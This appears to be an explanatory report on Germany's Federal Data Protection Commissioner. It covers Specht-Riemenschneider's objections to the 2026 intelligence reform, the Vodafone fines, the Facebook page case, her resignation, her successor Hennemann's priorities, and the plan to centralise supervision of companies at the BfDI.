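The BND may shut down the servers of a foreign state's hackers if nobody else can avert the threat. The July draft would also have let it keep watching a person for up to 72 hours after they entered Germany.

In her statement on the draft, Specht-Riemenschneider asked how anyone would still separate the BND's tasks from those of the domestic services, the police, prosecutors and the armed forces. If several authorities may watch the same person, each intrusion might be acceptable on its own but unlawful in combination with the others. She also considered the thresholds for surveillance too low and too vague, and therefore unconstitutional. According to Joswig's (2026) summary in *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragte über Geheimdienstreform*, she considered the reform highly unconstitutional.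 The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group that litigates over fundamental rights, gave an example of a low threshold. It read the draft to mean that putting up stickers or tearing down posters could be enough to justify surveillance.

The government argued that the threat had changed. It cited plots to kill managers of German arms companies and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport, and it named Russia, China and Iran as the main sources of hostile intelligence activity. German authorities had prevented several terrorist attacks only because foreign services, such as those of the United States, had warned them, and the government wanted to end this dependence. According to Bitkom's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), eight in ten companies expected hybrid attacks, which combine means such as sabotage and hacking, to cause a serious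 crisis in Germany.

These are strong reasons for better intelligence, but they do not resolve her objections about thresholds and oversight. The Constitutional Court's end-of-2026 deadline also explains only part of the bill, because it applied to the rules for the BND's monitoring of communications between Germany and other countries, not to the BfV's new powers to enter homes.

The CDU/CSU and SPD coalition made some late changes to the intelligence services reform. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, found better protection for people bound by professional secrecy and slightly more oversight. The BfV would get access only to particular Federal Police cameras, not all of them. But the coalition also extended the BfV's remit to organised crime groups suspected of supporting anti-constitutional activities. Leisegang and Biselli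 expected the new advance check on the BND's entry into homes to have little effect.

The Bundestag passed the amended bill on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The governing parties voted for it, and the far-right AfD and the Left Party voted against it. Sonja Eichwede of the SPD said that the BfV could act only where the police could not, and that every active measure would be checked in advance. Clara Bünger of the Left Party replied that the BfV would be doing police work without court control and under much weaker conditions.

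The Greens abstained because they supported only half of the package. Konstantin von Notz, who had helped to find Specht-Riemenschneider for the post in 2024, said his group approved of the BND's new rules and of oversight by the Independent Control Council. It rejected the rules for the BfV, including facial comparison on the internet without a meaningful threshold. The party that had put her forward therefore did not side with her against the transfer of oversight, which she had fought since her first day.

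Von Notz and Bünger both expect the law to face difficulties at the Constitutional Court. Specht-Riemenschneider had left office by the time of the vote, but her successor, Hennemann, had also taken up the issue, criticising the plans for the services when he first presented his priorities in October (Dachwitz, 2026, *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*).

### Complaints and the Vodafone fines

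The office's ordinary caseload grew quickly during her term. It received about 7,800 complaints and enquiries in 2023 and 11,824 in 2025, a third more than in 2024. Formal complaints more than doubled over the same period, from about 2,500 in 2023 to over 5,300 in 2025. In response, she set up a central system for handling complaints and a unit for dialogue with citizens. In 2025 the office also carried out 80 on-site inspections and 40 written checks, and organisations reported 9,110 of their own data breaches to it.

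The BfDI's biggest penalty came in June 2025, when it imposed two fines totalling 45 million euros on Vodafone's German company. The first, 15 million euros, was for failing to properly check and monitor the partner agencies that sell contracts on Vodafone's behalf. The BfDI reported that dishonest employees at these agencies had invented contracts or changed existing ones at customers' expense. The second, 30 million euros, was for weak identity checks when customers used the company's online portal together with its telephone hotline. Outsiders could get access to eSIM profiles, the digital equivalent of a SIM card. The annual report for 2025 also lists fines totalling 177,500 euros against a telecoms provider.

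Specht-Riemenschneider acknowledged that her office could do little outside the few industries it supervises. She said that a year in office had made her think harder about whether the law works in practice, because data brokers unlawfully process data billions of times and the authorities cannot reach them. She welcomed the growing number of people suing for damages as a useful complement to official enforcement.

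She also began commissioning representative surveys in 2025 to find out what citizens wanted. Two thirds of respondents said they could well imagine using a service that manages their consent to cookies, the kind of tool she had called for as a scholar. Her office recognised the first such service that year. Take-up was slow, and she thought politicians might have avoided this by asking consumers earlier.

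### The government's Facebook page

In February 2023, under Kelber, the BfDI ordered the Federal Press Office to stop running the government's Facebook page. Visitors to the page hand data to Meta, Facebook's owner, and the BfDI held that the Press Office shared responsibility for what happened to the data. The BfDI relied on a 2018 European Court of Justice judgment that the operator of a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook. The Press Office and Meta both sued.

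Specht-Riemenschneider continued the case. She considered social media an important way to reach people and insisted that she did not want to keep the government off it. But she wanted citizens to be able to rely on the state not to expose their data to abuse when it uses a platform.

The Cologne Administrative Court annulled the order in July 2025, although it dismissed Meta's own action on three of four points, according to BfDI. The judges found that the link between running the page and the cookies Meta places on visitors' devices was too weak, because Meta can place the same cookies when people visit other parts of Facebook. In their view, only Meta had to obtain consent, and the Press Office was not jointly responsible for the processing.

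If the Facebook ruling stands, German authorities would largely lose the ability to put pressure on Meta through the public bodies that use its services. The Irish authority leads on complaints against Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. Specht-Riemenschneider said she was not satisfied with the ruling, and the office appealed. In a separate case, the same court upheld the office's measures against the Federal Agency for Technical Relief, a civil protection body.

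## Why did she leave early, and what is the office working on now?

Specht-Riemenschneider announced her resignation on 17 March 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten*), about eighteen months into a five-year term. According to heise, she said that the office needed someone who was "present at all times and without restriction" and that she needed time to recover fully.

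She also promised to stay until there was a successor, because the post must not be vacant "even for a moment". It had been vacant for eight weeks before her appointment in 2024. Because she stayed on, some of her sharpest criticism of the government came after she had announced her departure, including her May attack on the intelligence plans and her statement on the July draft.

### Moritz Hennemann

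The Greens and the FDP, which had put her forward, were no longer in government. This time the CDU/CSU chose the candidate, Moritz Hennemann, and its coalition partner, the SPD, agreed to vote for him, according to Rath's *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026). The Bundestag elected him unopposed on 25 June 2026, ntv's *Bundestag wählt den Juristen Hennemann zum neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2026) reported. He needed 316 of the 630 possible votes. The two governing parties had won 328 seats in 2025, so they could elect him without the opposition, with only twelve votes to spare.

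The search took just over three months, much less than in 2024, when the coalition also had to replace an incumbent who wanted to stay. Hennemann took over at the end of September. According to Kulbatzki (2026), in *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*, he is due to serve a full five years rather than the three years left in his predecessor's term.

Hennemann was 41 when he took office and had been a law professor at Freiburg. Before that he held the chair for information and data law at Passau, as Specht-Riemenschneider had a few years earlier. Much of his research was on what data contribute to innovation and the economy.

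Industry associations welcomed Hennemann. Bitkom (2026) said that he stood for a pragmatic approach, like his predecessor, and hoped he would interpret data protection in ways that encourage innovation. eco (2026), the association of the internet industry, praised his ability to combine data protection, data law and digital innovation. On netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights, Dachwitz (2026) wrote that Hennemann was regarded as an advocate of business-oriented data protection. All three expect him to look favourably on the use of data, and they differ mainly on whether that is welcome in a supervisor.

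Hennemann said he wanted to be balanced, neither especially strict nor especially lax, and that ideally data would flow well but follow rules. Almost any supervisor could say this, so his first decisions will be better evidence of his approach. He showed an early sign of independence by repeating Specht-Riemenschneider's constitutional objections to the intelligence reform, even though the party that had chosen him was promoting it.

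### The office's current priorities

Hennemann presented his priorities to journalists in Berlin on 6 October 2026 and then to members of the Bundestag. The Bundestag's *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann stellt sich vor* (2026) lists them as modernising the state, digital sovereignty and following leaps in technology with foresight. These priorities are broad, and what they mean in practice will depend on the office's powers and the government's plans.

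Modernising the state largely means moving public services online and letting authorities reuse data they already hold. In the coalition agreement of April 2025, quoted in *Leitlinien zur Reform des Datenschutzes in Deutschland* (2025), the parties promise to replace cumbersome consent procedures in state services with a right to object. The electronic patient record already works this way. Since the BfDI supervises federal authorities, it can tell them at the design stage which data they may reuse and how people must be able to object.

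Digital sovereignty usually means that a state can run its own systems without depending on a few foreign suppliers. The issue comes up for the BfDI when, for example, a federal authority wants to store personal data with an American cloud company. The office cannot choose the supplier, but it can examine who would have access to the data and prohibit an unlawful arrangement.

The work on new technology probably continues what the office began under Specht-Riemenschneider, with its discussions of brain-computer interfaces and its ReguLab sandbox. The office aims to settle legal questions before a technology is in wide use, while it is still easy to change.

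Her three subjects were health, artificial intelligence and security. AI fits under Hennemann's heading of new technology. Health and security are no longer headings, though the office still supervises the statutory health insurers and he criticised the intelligence reform within days of taking office. The larger difference is that Specht-Riemenschneider named fields where data handling can seriously harm people, whereas Hennemann's priorities of modernising the state and digital sovereignty are also aims of the government he supervises. Germany's digital ministry has "state modernisation" in its name. These shared aims may persuade ministries to consult the office early, as she had asked them to, but they could also make it more awkward for the office to stop a project that the government considers urgent.

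### Data protection reform and freedom of information

Hennemann took office shortly after Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany must finally use its "data treasure" to remain competitive. According to Dachwitz, Hennemann had "great understanding" for reforming the GDPR after ten years and wanted it to become clearer and more practical. He welcomed plans for a German code of data law and the debate on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR, being negotiated in Brussels.

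Among other changes, he hoped for an end to the legal uncertainty about training AI. Specht-Riemenschneider's office could only address that uncertainty with a consultation and a guide, whereas an amendment would also bind the courts.

The coalition's leaders wanted to go much further. In July 2026 they agreed to press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies, non-commercial activities and low-risk processing from the GDPR. According to *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (Dachwitz, 2026), 99 percent of German companies would no longer be covered. That figure counts companies, not data, and large companies presumably hold far more data each. But small companies, such as a medical practice or an app developer that records its users' locations, can also hold very sensitive data. Germany cannot introduce the exemption alone, because the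 GDPR is EU law.

The coalition also plans to cut back freedom of information, which is part of the commissioner's job. During the 2025 coalition talks, CDU/CSU negotiators wanted to abolish the federal freedom of information law in its existing form, and the coalition promised in its final agreement to reform it. When a federal body refuses a request, the applicant can turn to the BfDI, who can mediate or formally object but cannot order the body to release the record. This means the right depends mainly on the wording of the law and on the courts, and a new legal exception would leave the commissioner few grounds to challenge a refusal.

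Hennemann criticised the erosion of freedom of information at his first press conference. His statements suggest that he is sympathetic to the government's aim of making data easier to use, but he has opposed plans that would give the state more surveillance powers or let it disclose less about itself.

### Moving the supervision of companies to Bonn

The federal government wants to transfer the supervision of most companies from the 16 state data protection authorities to the BfDI. Of the proposed reforms, this one would change the office most.

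In the coalition agreement of 9 April 2025, the parties promised to concentrate supervision at the BfDI "in the interest of business". The state authorities had objected during the negotiations, arguing that small and medium-sized companies and freelancers, who make up 99.2 percent of German businesses, benefit most from having a familiar authority nearby (Datenschutzbehörden der Länder, 2025). They agreed that companies needed uniform interpretation and simpler procedures, but denied that centralisation would reduce bureaucracy.

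For some time it was unclear what the coalition meant. According to Dachwitz (2025), in *Kommt der Kahlschlag?*, the SPD and the state authorities had published proposals by September 2025, but the CDU/CSU had not disclosed its plans. One milder option was to let each state authority specialise, so that a single authority would handle each field nationwide.

On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to carry out a reform by the end of 2027. *Stellungnahme zur Vorlage 18/4897* (2026), an opinion for the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, quotes their stated aim as uniform interpretation and more efficiency "in the interplay of the supervisory authorities". This wording helps to explain the later dispute, because an interplay needs more than one authority. The states could reasonably believe they had agreed to better cooperation and not to losing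 the work.

Specht-Riemenschneider was open to centralisation while in office, provided that the BfDI received enough staff. Hennemann agrees, calling the plan "expedient" and expecting his office to grow accordingly. The state authorities estimated that the BfDI would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, but Specht-Riemenschneider told netzpolitik.org in 2025 that the additional need was somewhere between the high tens and the low hundreds. Both sides had an interest in the estimate, since it affects how expensive or easy the reform looks.

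### What the cabinet decided

The cabinet adopted two pages of key points on 2 December 2026, drafted in the ministry of Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt (CSU). Cornelißen (2026), in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*, describes the main changes:

- The BfDI would supervise business "as completely as possible". The states would keep their own public bodies and private bodies that are not commercial, such as clubs.
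- A president elected by the Bundestag and a vice-president elected by the Bundesrat would lead the authority.
- The authority could open branch offices if companies and citizens turn out to need local contacts.
- An advisory board with members from business, labour, research and civil society would point out new technical developments, but would have no part in the authority's daily work.
- The BfDI would also have the task of enabling data use, and its name would include the term.
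- The joint conference of the federal and state authorities would gain a basis in the Federal Data Protection Act and a permanent secretariat at the BfDI.

The government argues that 16 state authorities interpret the law differently, enforce it unevenly and spend too much effort on coordination, which burdens companies and slows innovation. *Kabinettsbeschluss* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the government also expects the states to need fewer staff, which would offset some of the new posts in Bonn. A company with sites in several states would deal with one authority. The commissioner would also supervise most of the German companies affected by decisions of the European Data Protection Board.

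Bitkom welcomed the plan. In *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) it reported that 93 percent of German companies consider a reform of supervision necessary. That shows widespread dissatisfaction, but not that all these companies want this particular reform. The Hesse data protection authority argues in *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) that companies have different interests on this question and prefer different structures.

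### Objections and the states' alternative

The state authorities called the key points legally untenable and expensive, and predicted considerable legal uncertainty during the transition. The legal objection could determine whether the law passes. The government relies on the federation's power to legislate on business and labour, and concludes that the Bundesrat does not have to consent. If the government is right, the Bundestag can outvote an objection from the states. Otherwise the states can block the law, and they have already shown that they want a different one.

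The reform is meant to make responsibilities clearer, but it may also start with disputes over which bodies count as commercial. German law does not sharply separate commercial from non-commercial bodies, so it is unclear, for instance, who would supervise a sports club that runs a restaurant.

The government has not said how many posts the BfDI would need, and everything in the key points depends on funding. Dachwitz (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*, warns that centralisation with too few staff would inevitably weaken supervision. The existing authorities already receive so many complaints that they hardly have time for inspections on their own initiative. Weaker supervision seems the most serious practical risk, because new staff in Bonn would have to learn the work while complaints kept arriving.

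Citizens might also lose something. According to the Hesse authority's *7 gute Gründe für eine eigenständige regionale Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), people are more willing to assert their rights when they can turn to someone nearby. Branch offices could help, but the key points do not require the BfDI to open any.

In July 2026 the Bundesrat adopted its own bill, which has been before the Bundestag since August. The *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2026) concedes that companies and researchers active in several states can face duplicate checks and inconsistent decisions. It would keep the state authorities, but once one had examined a matter, its result would bind all the others. The consumer federation vzbv also wants to keep several authorities. Its *Datenschutzaufsicht wirksam reformieren* (2026) calls for a stronger joint conference with more binding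 coordination and clearly assigned responsibility for cases that cross state borders.

The Bundesrat's model would avoid moving hundreds of jobs and address the complaint about duplicate checks. But the first authority to examine a matter would settle it for the whole country, so companies might try to bring their projects to the authority they expect to be most lenient.

The interior ministry still has to turn the cabinet's key points into a bill amending the Federal Data Protection Act, which the cabinet and the Bundestag then have to approve. The Bundestag also decides on the money for new posts. The government has announced the law for 2027, and a BfDI spokesperson considered a transfer feasible from 2028. Until then, companies continue to deal with the authority of their own state.
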